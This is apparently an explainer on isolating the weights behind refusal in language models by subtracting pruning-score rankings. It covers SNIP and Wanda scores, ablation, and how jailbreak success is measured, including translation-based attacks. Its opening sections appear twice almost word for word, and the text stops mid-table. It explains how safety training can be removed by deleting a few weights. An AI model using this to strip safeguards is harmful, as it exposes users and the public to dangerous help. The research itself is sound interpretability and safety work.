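# Isolating the Components Behind One Behaviour in a Language Model by Set Difference: Separating Safety from General Capability

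## Behaviours, components and the aim of isolating them

A language model trained for public use will normally refuse to help with a crime, for example when a user asks for five key steps to commit a fraud. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, point out how much ordinary language ability this refusal requires. The model has to register that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal and the intent harmful, and then word a reply that turns the user down. Only part of this work is specific to safety, because the model also has to read requests and word replies when users ask for recipes or cover letters.

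Isolation by set difference is a way to look for the part of a language model responsible for refusal. Researchers rank the network's components by how much each matters to refusing, rank them again by how much each matters to general ability, and remove from the first list any that also rank high on the second. If the method works, a small set of components remains that serve refusal and little else. The same procedure applies to any behaviour for which someone can collect examples, though refusal was the first case.

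A language model learns to refuse harmful requests late in training. It first learns to predict text, and at that point it will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other. Developers then train it on example dialogues and on human judgements of which reply is better. The part of this stage that teaches it to refuse is called safety training. The refusals it produces are fragile. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts or other manipulations that get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new data, can also weaken refusals, even when the new data are harmless. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest number of links in the network that contribute only to safety. If there are few such links, a small disturbance is enough to break refusals, which would partly explain why they are fragile.

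Developers who knew where those links are could also protect them. They could hold the links fixed while a customer fine-tunes the model, or train a later model so that safety is harder to remove without damaging other abilities. A more basic scientific question is how modular these networks are. Training adjusts billions of numbers at once, without anyone designing a module for refusal, so a behaviour may end up concentrated in a small part of the network or spread across all of it. One way to find out is to remove a part and see which other abilities get worse.

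### The parts of a model

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them in two steps. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the steps for the token at position *i*, leaving out some details, as

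$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, processes each token's vector separately. Attention consists of many heads working in parallel, each of which weights earlier tokens in its own way. Wei and colleagues studied two Llama 2 chat models, the smaller of which has about seven billion parameters and 1,024 heads. Meta released these models in 2023, so they are now several generations old.

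Attention and the MLP both consist mostly of matrix multiplications. A Llama layer has seven large matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP. A weight is a single number in one of these matrices. A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer, along with the row or column of weights that connects it to the rest of the network.

A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Any matrix is a sum of simpler matrices that each write along a single output direction. Wei and colleagues call these pieces "ranks" and look for the ones that matter to safety, just as they do with weights. Other researchers look for directions in the token vectors themselves. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a direction that tracks whether a request is harmful from one that tracks whether the model will refuse.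 A post with the same title describes a test in which the researchers took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the model's vectors along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) adds that the two directions diverge only in certain layers, and reports the same structure in five model families. So in the fraud example, recognising harm and declining seem to be partly separate steps, even within the safety-specific share of the work.

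The literature uses the word "neuron" for different things, which causes confusion. Wei and colleagues use it for a single weight. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an output unit with its full row of weights, which is closer to common usage. Wei and colleagues report that safety-critical "neurons" make up about 3% of the model. Their procedure removes at most a few per cent of the weights in each row, throughout the network, but a reader used to the common meaning will think it removes 3% of the units entirely and leaves the rest intact. It is safer to call the single number a weight, keep "neuron" for the hidden unit, and use "component" for anything researchers can score and remove, whether a weight, a neuron, an attention head or a direction.

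To learn what a component does, researchers ablate (remove) it, usually by setting it to zero, and run the model again. To ablate a direction, they subtract from each vector the part that lies along it. Ablating seven billion weights one at a time would take too much computation, so researchers first estimate each component's importance from a calibration dataset, a sample of prompts and responses.

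The calibration dataset determines which behaviour the scores measure. Wei and colleagues paired 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection, with Llama 2's own refusals, which picks out components that matter for refusing. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, also used AdvBench but paired its prompts with harmful answers from jailbroken models, which picks out components that matter for complying. For general ability, both teams used Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers, after filtering out anything related to safety.

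Even the meaning of "refusal" depends on the responses in the dataset. Wei and colleagues made a second version of their dataset that kept only the opening verdict, such as "I am sorry", and it worked about as well as the full replies for finding safety-critical weights. One comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that the scores may reflect producing an apology more than weighing harm.

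## Behaviours, components and the aim of isolating them

A language model trained for public use will normally refuse to help with a crime. If a user asks for five key steps to commit a fraud, the model apologises and declines. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, point out that this refusal takes a lot of ordinary language ability. The model has to register that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal and the intent harmful, and then word a refusal. It also reads requests and words replies when it helps with recipes and cover letters, so only part of the work of refusing is specific to safety.

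Isolation by set difference is a way to look for the part of the network responsible for refusal. Researchers rank the network's components by their importance to refusal and again by their importance to general ability, then remove from the first list any that also rank high on the second. If the method works, what remains is a small set of components that serve refusal and little else. Researchers can apply the same procedure to any behaviour they can collect examples of, but they first used it on refusal.

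Language models learn to refuse late in training. A model first learns to predict text, and at that point it will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other. Developers then train it on example dialogues and on human judgements of which reply is better. The part of this stage that teaches it to refuse is called safety training. The resulting refusals are fragile. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts or other manipulations that draw out an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new data, can also weaken refusals, even when the new data are harmless. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest number of links in the network that contribute only to safety. If there are few such links, a small disturbance is enough to break refusals, which would partly explain the fragility.

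Developers who knew where those links are could also hold them fixed while a customer fine-tunes the model, or train a later model so that safety is harder to remove without damaging its other abilities. A more basic scientific question is how modular these networks are. Training adjusts billions of numbers at once, and nobody designs a module for refusal, so a behaviour may depend on a small part of the network or be spread across all of it. One way to find out is to remove a part and see what else stops working.

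### The parts of a model

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them in two steps. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the steps for the token at position *i*, leaving out some details, as

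$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, processes each token's vector separately. Attention consists of many heads working in parallel, and each head selects information from earlier tokens in its own way. Wei and colleagues studied two Llama 2 chat models, which Meta released in 2023 and which are now several generations old. The smaller model has about seven billion weights and 1,024 heads.

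Attention and the MLP both work mostly by matrix multiplication. A Llama layer has seven large matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP. A weight is a single number in one of these matrices. A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer, together with the row or column of weights that connects it to other units.

A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Any matrix is a sum of simpler matrices that each write along a single output direction. Wei and colleagues call these simpler matrices "ranks" and search them for safety-specific parts, as they do with weights. Other researchers look for directions in the token vectors themselves. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a direction that tracks whether a request is harmful from one that tracks whether the model will refuse. In an experiment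 described in a post of the same title, the researchers took harmless requests and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the model's vectors along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) adds that the two directions diverge in certain layers, and reports the same structure in five model families. Recognising harm and declining therefore seem to be partly separate steps, even within the safety-specific part of the model's computation.

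The word "neuron" causes confusion in this literature. Wei and colleagues use it for a single weight. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, use it for an output unit with its full row of weights, which is closer to common usage. Wei and colleagues report that safety-critical "neurons" make up about 3% of the model. Their procedure removes a small share of the weights from each of many rows throughout the network, but a reader used to the common meaning will imagine that it removes three whole units out of every hundred. It is safer to call a single weight a weight, to keep "neuron" for the hidden unit, and to use "component" for anything that researchers can score and remove, whether a weight, a neuron, an attention head or a direction.

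In ablation, researchers remove a component, usually by setting it to zero, and run the model again to learn what the component does. To ablate a direction, they subtract from each vector the part that lies along that direction. Ablating seven billion weights one at a time would take too much computation, so researchers first estimate each component's importance from a sample of prompts and responses, called the calibration dataset.

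The calibration dataset determines which behaviour the scores measure. To score components for refusing, Wei and colleagues paired 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection, with Llama 2's own refusals. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, also started from AdvBench but paired its prompts with harmful answers from jailbroken models, so they scored components for complying. For general ability, both teams used versions of Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers, after filtering out anything related to safety.

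Even "refusal" can be a broader or narrower behaviour, depending on the responses in the dataset. Wei and colleagues made a second version of their dataset that kept only the opening verdict, such as "I am sorry", and it worked about as well as the full replies for finding safety-critical weights. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the scores may reflect producing an apology more than any deeper assessment of harm.

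### Measuring what a removal does

An ablation experiment of this kind needs to measure both what the model lost and what it kept. Wei and colleagues measured what it kept, its general ability or utility, by averaging its accuracy on six standard benchmarks of reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and school science. Three of the benchmarks offer two answers to choose from and the others nearly always offer four, so guessing scores about 0.375. The intact seven-billion-weight model scores 0.58, only about 0.2 above chance, so a drop of 0.07 removes about a third of its advantage over guessing.

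Fixed-choice tests also do not require the model to write a coherent paragraph. Orgad and colleagues used a much wider set of tests, including mathematics, programming, factual recall and instruction following. The largest drop in performance they found was in instruction following, which the six older benchmarks do not cover.

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Wei and colleagues computed it on 100 AdvBench prompts, counting an attack as a success if the reply contained no phrases typical of a refusal. This method takes little compute and is still used. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a list of about 30 patterns, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues also used phrase matching, but warned that it does not assess whether a reply is coherent or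 harmful, and added a separate classifier for harm.

This weakness matters a great deal in ablation work because removing too many components, or the wrong ones, can leave a model unable to form sentences. Gibberish contains no apology, so phrase matching counts it as a successful attack, and the broken model looks like one that has lost only its safety training.

StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, avoids this particular mistake. A second language model reads the reply, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

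$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

For gibberish, "refused" is 0, so the first factor is 1. But both ratings are at the bottom of their scales, so the second factor is 0 and the reply gets the same score as a refusal.

| Reply to a harmful request | Phrase matching | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock apology | Attack failed | 0 |
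| Refusal in words that are not on the list | Attack succeeded | 0 |
| Gibberish | Attack succeeded | 0 |
| Specific, convincing answer | Attack succeeded | Close to 1 |

Souly and colleagues checked both methods against human raters on 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated success by 0.484 on average, and their own scoring instructions overstated it by 0.012. Phrase matching's ranking of jailbreak methods was also negatively correlated with the human ranking (−0.39).

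*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a model grading the replies by the StrongREJECT instructions gave 2.7%. The team read 50 final replies from one of the tested models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

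Graded scores also have problems. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, the StrongREJECT instructions gave 37.3%, but a classifier that Nguyen and colleagues ran, trained on human preferences, found no successes. Without human labels for those replies, we can't tell which result was right.

The StrongREJECT score is also ambiguous in a way that matters for ablation, because a zero can mean either that the model refused or that it could not answer. Orgad and colleagues aimed to remove the ability to produce harmful answers. They report that models stripped of both this ability and refusal often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. The score for such text is correctly low, but it doesn't show whether the model lost one specific ability or became worse at writing in general. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a proposal by Cai and colleagues that would help, which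 is to grade separately whether the model broke its safeguard, whether the reply had substance, and whether its content was accurate.

The number of tries and the choice of prompts can also shift an attack success rate without any change in the model. In one test, Wei and colleagues drew five replies per prompt and counted a success if any of them passed. If each reply has a one-in-ten chance of passing and the draws are independent, using five replies instead of one raises the rate from 10% to 41%. As for the prompts, Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 ask for bomb-making instructions. Wei and colleagues split AdvBench into calibration and test prompts, so near-copies can appear in both sets.

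### Where the method came from

The scores come from pruning, the practice of deleting weights that a network can do without, which dates from the late 1980s. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, devised a score for image classifiers that they could compute from one batch of examples before training. The score depends on the examples, so the highest-scoring connections can differ between datasets. Sun and colleagues followed with Wanda, a score for language models that needs only a small calibration set and no retraining. Both teams wanted to find the least important weights and discard them. The reasoning from removal is older and comes from the study of brain damage. Neuropsychologists speak of a dissociation when a lesion impairs one function and spares another. As *Methods matter* explains, the case is stronger when a lesion elsewhere does the reverse, which is called a double dissociation.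 Broca's patients could understand language but hardly speak it, while Wernicke's spoke fluently and understood little. Researchers have since applied this reasoning to artificial networks, as in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, and Orgad and colleagues explicitly compare their work to lesion studies. Wei and colleagues combined pruning scores with this reasoning in 2024. They computed a pruning score once on refusals and once on general instructions, then deleted the weights that ranked high only for refusals to see what the model lost.

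## Scoring how much a component matters to a behaviour

The most direct way to score a weight is to set it to zero and see how much the behaviour suffers. Researchers measure the damage with the loss. For a prompt and a response, Wei and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}),$$

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to that exact response. If the response is a refusal, a low loss means that the model is likely to refuse in those words. An ablation that raises the loss by 0.4 multiplies the probability by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67, so the refusal becomes a third less likely.

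Since ablating every weight in turn would take too long, importance scores estimate this change in the loss instead.

### The SNIP score

SNIP gets its estimate from the gradient. For a weight *w*, the gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w$ is the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as *w* increases slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slope for every weight at once. If the loss were a straight line in *w*, moving the weight by some amount would change the loss by that amount times the slope. Setting *w* to zero is a move of −*w*, so

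$$\mathcal{L}(w{=}0) - \mathcal{L}(w) \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}.$$

This is a first-order approximation. It uses the slope at the weight's current value and ignores any change in the slope on the way to zero. The SNIP score is the size of the estimate without its sign:

$$I(w, x) = \left| w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \right|.$$

Lee and colleagues derived the same quantity by multiplying each weight by a switch, which is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent. They then calculated how fast the loss changes as the switch starts to decrease from 1. By the chain rule, this rate is the weight times its gradient. A large gradient therefore counts for little if the weight is already close to zero, because removing the connection barely changes the weight.

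They dropped the sign because they pruned networks before training and wanted to keep any connection that could raise or lower the loss, since training could then make use of it. Wei and colleagues kept the absolute value when they applied the score to trained language models. They take it separately for each example and then average over the calibration dataset. A high score means that removing the weight would noticeably change the probability of typical responses, in either direction.

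### Keeping the sign

Orgad and colleagues wanted to find the weights that actively produce a behaviour, so they kept the sign:

$$I_{\text{signed}}(w) = \text{mean over examples of } \; w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}.$$

The estimated change in loss is minus this quantity. A negative score therefore means that removing the weight would raise the loss, so the weight supports the response. A positive score means that the weight holds the response back. The sign convention varies between papers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used the same method to study models that give in to a user's false claims, but they put the minus sign inside the score, so a positive value marks a supporting weight.

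Suppose a weight scores +0.4 on one example and −0.4 on another. Removing it would make the first response about one and a half times as likely and the second a third less likely. The mean of the absolute values is 0.4, which might put the weight near the top of a ranking. The signed mean is 0, so by that measure the weight would not rank as important. Both means are correct, because the weight matters to each response but removing it would not shift the behaviour in a consistent direction.

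Orgad and colleagues use the signed score for the behaviour they want to remove, because removing weights with the wrong sign would strengthen it. They use the absolute score for general ability, because they want to spare every weight with a large effect in either direction and because, they say, the sign is more sensitive to noise. In their tests, this combination gave the best trade-off between removing the behaviour and preserving general ability. Wei and colleagues used absolute scores throughout, so their target set for refusal can include weights that work against refusing.

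The signed score has a weakness too, because its average over a dataset equals the weight times the gradient of the average loss, which training pushes towards zero. *Prospect Pruning* (2022) notes that the first-order term is negligible once a network has converged, which is why older pruning methods used the curvature of the loss instead. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* that developers often stop training early or regularise it, so there is no reason to assume that the gradient has vanished.

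A component's score in a language model probably depends on the calibration dataset. At each token, the gradient shrinks as the model's probability for that token approaches 1. A safety-trained model assigns probabilities near 1 to many of the tokens in its own refusals, so the score will come mainly from the few tokens where another was plausible. Harmful answers should produce larger gradients because training has made them less likely. This may be why Orgad and colleagues had less success when they computed signed scores on refusals and found that removing the selected weights did not properly remove refusal. However, they also removed far fewer weights than Wei and colleagues had, so the comparison does not show whether the dataset was the cause. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids part of the problem, because gradients with opposite signs no longer cancel across examples.

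Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, point out that both versions rely on the loss on a response, which is only a proxy for safety. An ablation that turns "I cannot" into "I can't" raises the loss, though the model still refuses. They propose having a second model judge how safe the replies are, and using the gradient of that judgement in the score instead of the gradient of the loss. They also replace the weight's size with a standard deviation, which estimates how much the weight is likely to vary. That change makes sense for fine-tuning, but an ablation changes a weight by exactly its own size, as SNIP assumes.

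Qi and colleagues compared the scores by adding random noise to the top 1% of weights, as ranked by each score, in an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 15.3% to 59.1% with their score and to 37.6% with SNIP. But they changed two parts of the score at once and tested it with noise instead of ablation, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from judging safety directly.

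### Wanda and a worked example

Wanda needs no gradient. In a matrix multiplication, each output is a sum of inputs times weights, and each row of the matrix holds the weights for one output. For the weight that connects input *j* to output *i*, Sun and colleagues define the score as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the norm of the input: the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens in the calibration dataset. If only this weight goes to zero, output *i* loses $W_{ij}$ times the input at every token. The score is therefore the exact size of the change in the layer's output, with no approximation.

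Sun and colleagues included the input in the score because large language models have a few input features with values about 100 times the usual size. A small weight on such a feature can affect the output more than a large weight on an ordinary one. When Wei and colleagues adapted the score to safety, they counted only the response tokens, not the prompt tokens.

The chain rule shows what Wanda leaves out. Let $g_t$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the row's output at token *t*, and $x_{jt}$ the value of input *j* at that token. For a single example, and the same tokens in both sums, the two scores are

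$$\text{SNIP} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \Big| \sum_t g_t\, x_{jt} \Big|, \qquad \text{Wanda} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \sqrt{\sum_t x_{jt}^2}.$$

Wanda has no $g_t$, the only term that depends on whether a change in the output would make the response more or less likely. Its score measures how strongly the layer uses a weight, not whether the weight promotes or suppresses the behaviour. The calibration dataset affects the score only through the size of the inputs, so a weight that the layer uses strongly whenever the model writes English will score highly on both refusals and recipes.

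A row of four weights, scored on one example, shows how far apart the results can be.

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Input norm | Value × gradient | SNIP | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.01 | 3 | +0.02 | 0.02 | 6.0 |
| Second | −0.5 | −0.8 | 1 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 3.0 | 5 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

The first weight ranks first by Wanda and last by SNIP. It is large and has a strong input, so removing it would change the layer's output a great deal, but the loss is almost flat in that direction. The second weight ranks first by SNIP because the loss is sensitive to it, but ties for last by Wanda because it contributes little to the output.

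The signed scores also show the direction of each weight's effect, which neither ranking does. All four products are positive, which in Orgad and colleagues' convention means that every weight in the row makes the response less likely. If the response is a refusal, removing the weight that SNIP ranks first would increase the likelihood of refusal the most.

By this reasoning, SNIP should be the better guide to a behaviour because it at least tracks the loss, but there is little practical evidence for this. Wei and colleagues mention that SNIP did slightly better than Wanda in early experiments, and they used only SNIP when they subtracted one set of weights from another.

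### Ranking within each row

Once every weight has a score, researchers must decide which weights to compare. Sun and colleagues rank each weight only against others in the same row and remove the same share of weights from every row. When they pruned language models, they found this consistently better than ranking across a whole layer, even when they scored weights by size alone. They found no such advantage in image classifiers and do not explain the difference.

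Wei and colleagues adopted ranking within rows to find important weights. With a cut-off of 1%, a row of 4,096 weights contributes its top 41 to the target set, whatever their scores. If a second row of four weights had SNIP scores a hundred times smaller than those in the table, ranking within rows would still take the top weight from each row, while ranking all eight weights together would take all four from the first row before any from the second.

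Choosing the target set this way spreads it evenly over the network. Rows unrelated to refusal contribute as many weights as rows central to it, so the number of target weights in a layer is not evidence of where refusal takes place. Differences between layers can appear, though, after researchers subtract the weights needed for general ability.

It makes sense to rank Wanda scores within rows because each row's scores measure changes in a different output, and the rest of the network may be far more sensitive to some outputs than to others. SNIP scores all estimate changes in the same loss, so in principle they are comparable across the network, and Lee and colleagues ranked them that way. Shapira and colleagues found that the scale of the raw scores can differ between matrices. They convert each score to a percentile within its matrix and rank the whole model by percentile, which also prevents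 a few matrices with large scores from filling the top of the ranking.

### Scoring whole neurons

Other researchers score a whole neuron at a time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, take a neuron to be one row or column of any large matrix, in attention or in the MLP. They score it by how much its removal changes the model's internal representation of a query *x*:

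$$\text{importance}(N, x) = \lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the representation after the neuron's layer, and $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is the same representation with the neuron set to zero. The calculation requires only a collection of harmful queries, with no responses. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its importance passes a threshold on every query in the collection.

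Requiring a neuron to pass on every query is a strict rule. A neuron that responds only to fraud will fail on any question about weapons. Even a neuron that passes on 99% of queries has only a 37% chance of passing on every query in a list of 100, if the failures are independent. The rule finds neurons that are active for harmful requests in general, and by design misses those that specialise in one kind of harm.

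Removing neurons one at a time is slow, so Zhao and colleagues score them in parallel. Their method is exact for the MLP, where a hidden unit adds its activation times a fixed vector of outgoing weights to the layer's output. The length of that product is the size of the change that removing the unit would cause, which makes the score much like Wanda's, but for a whole neuron. In attention, removing a unit alters how strongly tokens attend to each other, and the method estimates the change from the attention weights before and after. The MLP score is therefore a distance between output vectors and the attention score is a difference in attention weights, so they have different units. Zhao and colleagues report that 77% of Llama 2's safety neurons are in attention, but that share depends on how they matched the thresholds for the two scores.

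A large change in the representation may also have nothing to do with safety. A neuron that helps to parse any English sentence could pass the threshold on every query, harmful or harmless. Zhao and colleagues checked for such neurons afterwards by switching off the whole set. General benchmark scores fell only slightly, so these neurons cannot make up much of the set.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compare a model before and after safety training, a method they call activation contrasting. The earlier model writes a reply to each prompt, and both models then read the same prompt and reply. For each MLP neuron, the researchers record the activation in the earlier model, $a_t$, and in the safety-trained model, $a'_t$, at each of the *T* positions where the model predicts a token of the reply. The score is the root-mean-square difference:

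$$\text{change score} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t - a'_t)^2}.$$

Another version of the score uses replies from the safety-trained model. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences. Over four tokens, a shift of 1.0 on one token gives a score of 0.5, while a shift of 0.25 on each token gives 0.25.

The comparison makes sense only if a neuron has the same function in both models. Chen and colleagues ensured this by doing the safety training themselves, with a technique that rescales the activations of MLP neurons and leaves the underlying matrices unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the matrices, so in most released chat models a neuron may not have kept its earlier function. Often the earlier version isn't available either, and Qi and colleagues count the need for a pair of models as a drawback of the method.

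Activation contrasting finds what safety training changed, which may differ from what refusal requires. A neuron that responded to fraud before safety training and responds the same way afterwards scores zero, even if the model could not refuse without it. A neuron with a high score may have no effect on refusal, having changed only because its inputs from earlier neurons changed.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment. As the earlier model generated each token, they replaced the activations of its top-scoring neurons with those from the safety-trained model. Doing this for about 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total in each of the three models they tested, recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety score. Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect. This is good evidence that the top-scoring neurons account for most of what safety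 training added. It does not show that a safety-trained model would stop refusing without them, which ablation tests.

### Errors when many weights go at once

SNIP scores one weight at a time, but an ablation experiment removes thousands or millions at once. The estimated effect of removing the whole set is the sum of the individual estimates, and this sum can be badly wrong.

Suppose a toy network has two weights, both equal to 1, with output $y = w_1 + w_2$ and loss $(2 - y)^2$. The output is 2 and the loss is 0, its minimum, so both gradients are 0 and both SNIP scores are 0. Removing either weight alone raises the loss to 1. Removing both raises it to 4, which is more than the sum of the two separate increases.

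Shapira and colleagues write out the terms responsible. If *A* is the set of removed weights, then to second order the change in loss is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\sum_{w \in A} w \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{w \in A} w^2 H_{ww} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\substack{w, v \in A \\ w \neq v}} w v H_{wv},$$

where *H* contains the second derivatives of the loss. The first sum is the SNIP estimate with its sign. The second covers the curvature along each weight, and the third covers interactions between pairs. In the toy network the three sums are 0, 2 and 2. Interactions can also work the other way: if two weights do the same job, each can have a high score while removing the second adds little.

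*Hyperflux* (2025) describes the same failure in practice, where a first-order score is near zero for a weight that the network needs. It addresses this by measuring the slope after removing the weight and estimating the effect of putting it back. In the toy network, with one weight removed, this gives an estimated effect of 2. The true effect is 1, so the estimate is too high, but it does show that the weight matters.

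Another remedy is to remove a few weights, recompute the scores and repeat. Laurent and colleagues show that the error of a linear estimate grows with the square of the size of the change, so removing weights in many small steps is safer than in one large step. On three small image classifiers, more rounds of scoring greatly reduced the increase in loss from pruning. With enough rounds, the first-order score did about as well as one that included curvature.

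Repeated scoring matters more when more of the network is pruned. At the extreme sparsities tested in *Progressive Skeletonization* (2020), networks pruned after scoring once with SNIP could not learn and had 10% accuracy, while repeated scoring reached 89%. At less extreme sparsities, *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) found that 100 rounds of scoring made no meaningful difference.

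Experiments on language models remove much less. Wei and colleagues removed at most a few per cent of the weights, and Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 out of billions, all at once and without scoring again. This is somewhat reassuring, but the pruning studies discarded the lowest-scoring weights, while isolating a behaviour means removing some of the highest-scoring ones, to which the loss is most sensitive. Shapira and colleagues warn that even a small set of weights can lie along a direction of high curvature.

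Both teams use the scores only to choose weights, then measure the effect of removing those weights by running the ablated model. If a score is too high, the ablation will show a smaller effect than predicted. A score that is wrongly near zero is harder to catch, because the weight never enters the target set and nobody tests removing it.

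## Subtracting one set of components from another

A weight can score highly for refusal just because the model needs it to write English. When Wei and colleagues removed all the weights that scored highest for refusal, Llama 2 stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on the six general benchmarks also fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. They therefore subtracted from this set the weights that also ranked high for general ability.

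### The isolated set

Within each row of a matrix, the target set $S^s(q)$ contains the top *q*% of weights by their importance for refusal (*s* stands for safety). The reference set $S^u(p)$ contains the top *p*% by their importance for general ability (*u* stands for utility). The isolated set is the difference:

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p).$$

A weight is in the isolated set if it meets the cutoff for refusal but not the cutoff for general ability. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to whole neurons and describes *q* as controlling coverage and *p* as controlling how strict the filter is. Raising *q* can only add weights to the isolated set, and raising *p* can only remove them.

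In a row of ten weights with *q* = 40 and *p* = 30, the target set holds four weights and the reference set holds three.

| Weight | Score for refusal | Score for general ability | In target set | In reference set | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | yes | yes | no |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | yes | no | yes |
| D | 0.45 | 0.38 | yes | no | yes |
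| E | 0.30 | 0.80 | no | yes | no |
| F | 0.25 | 0.04 | no | no | no |
| G | 0.20 | 0.30 | no | no | no |
| H | 0.15 | 0.20 | no | no | no |
| I | 0.10 | 0.15 | no | no | no |
| J | 0.05 | 0.02 | no | no | no |

The isolated set is C and D. If *p* drops to 20, A leaves the reference set and enters the isolated set. If *p* rises to 40, D enters the reference set and the isolated set contains only C. Raising *q* to 60 while *p* stays at 30 adds E and F to the target set, but E is also in the reference set, so the isolated set gains only F.

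If the two calibration datasets were identical, the two rankings would be identical too, and equal values of *p* and *q* would leave no weights after subtraction. But when *q* is larger than *p*, some weights remain even if the rankings agree perfectly. For example, a *q* of 8 and a *p* of 5 always leave at least 3% of the weights. The remainder is therefore evidence of a difference between two behaviours only to the extent that it exceeds *q* − *p* percent of the weights.

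### What the size of the remainder reveals

Every weight in the target set is either isolated or shared with the reference set, so the size of the remainder gives the overlap. With *p* and *q* both at 5, Wei and colleagues report that 2.41% of the weights in the smaller Llama 2 model remain. The rest is a calculation from their table, not a result they state. The shared weights are 5 − 2.41 = 2.59% of the model, which is 52% of the target set. The Jaccard index, which divides the shared weights by all the weights in either set, is

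$$J = \frac{2.59}{5 + 5 - 2.59} \approx 0.35.$$

Two random sets that each contain 5% of the model would share 5% of 5%, or 0.25% of the model. This overlap is 5% of the target set and gives a Jaccard index of about 0.026. The same calculation applies to other rows of the table where both sets use the same cutoff.

| Sets | Weights remaining | Share of target set also in reference set | Jaccard index |
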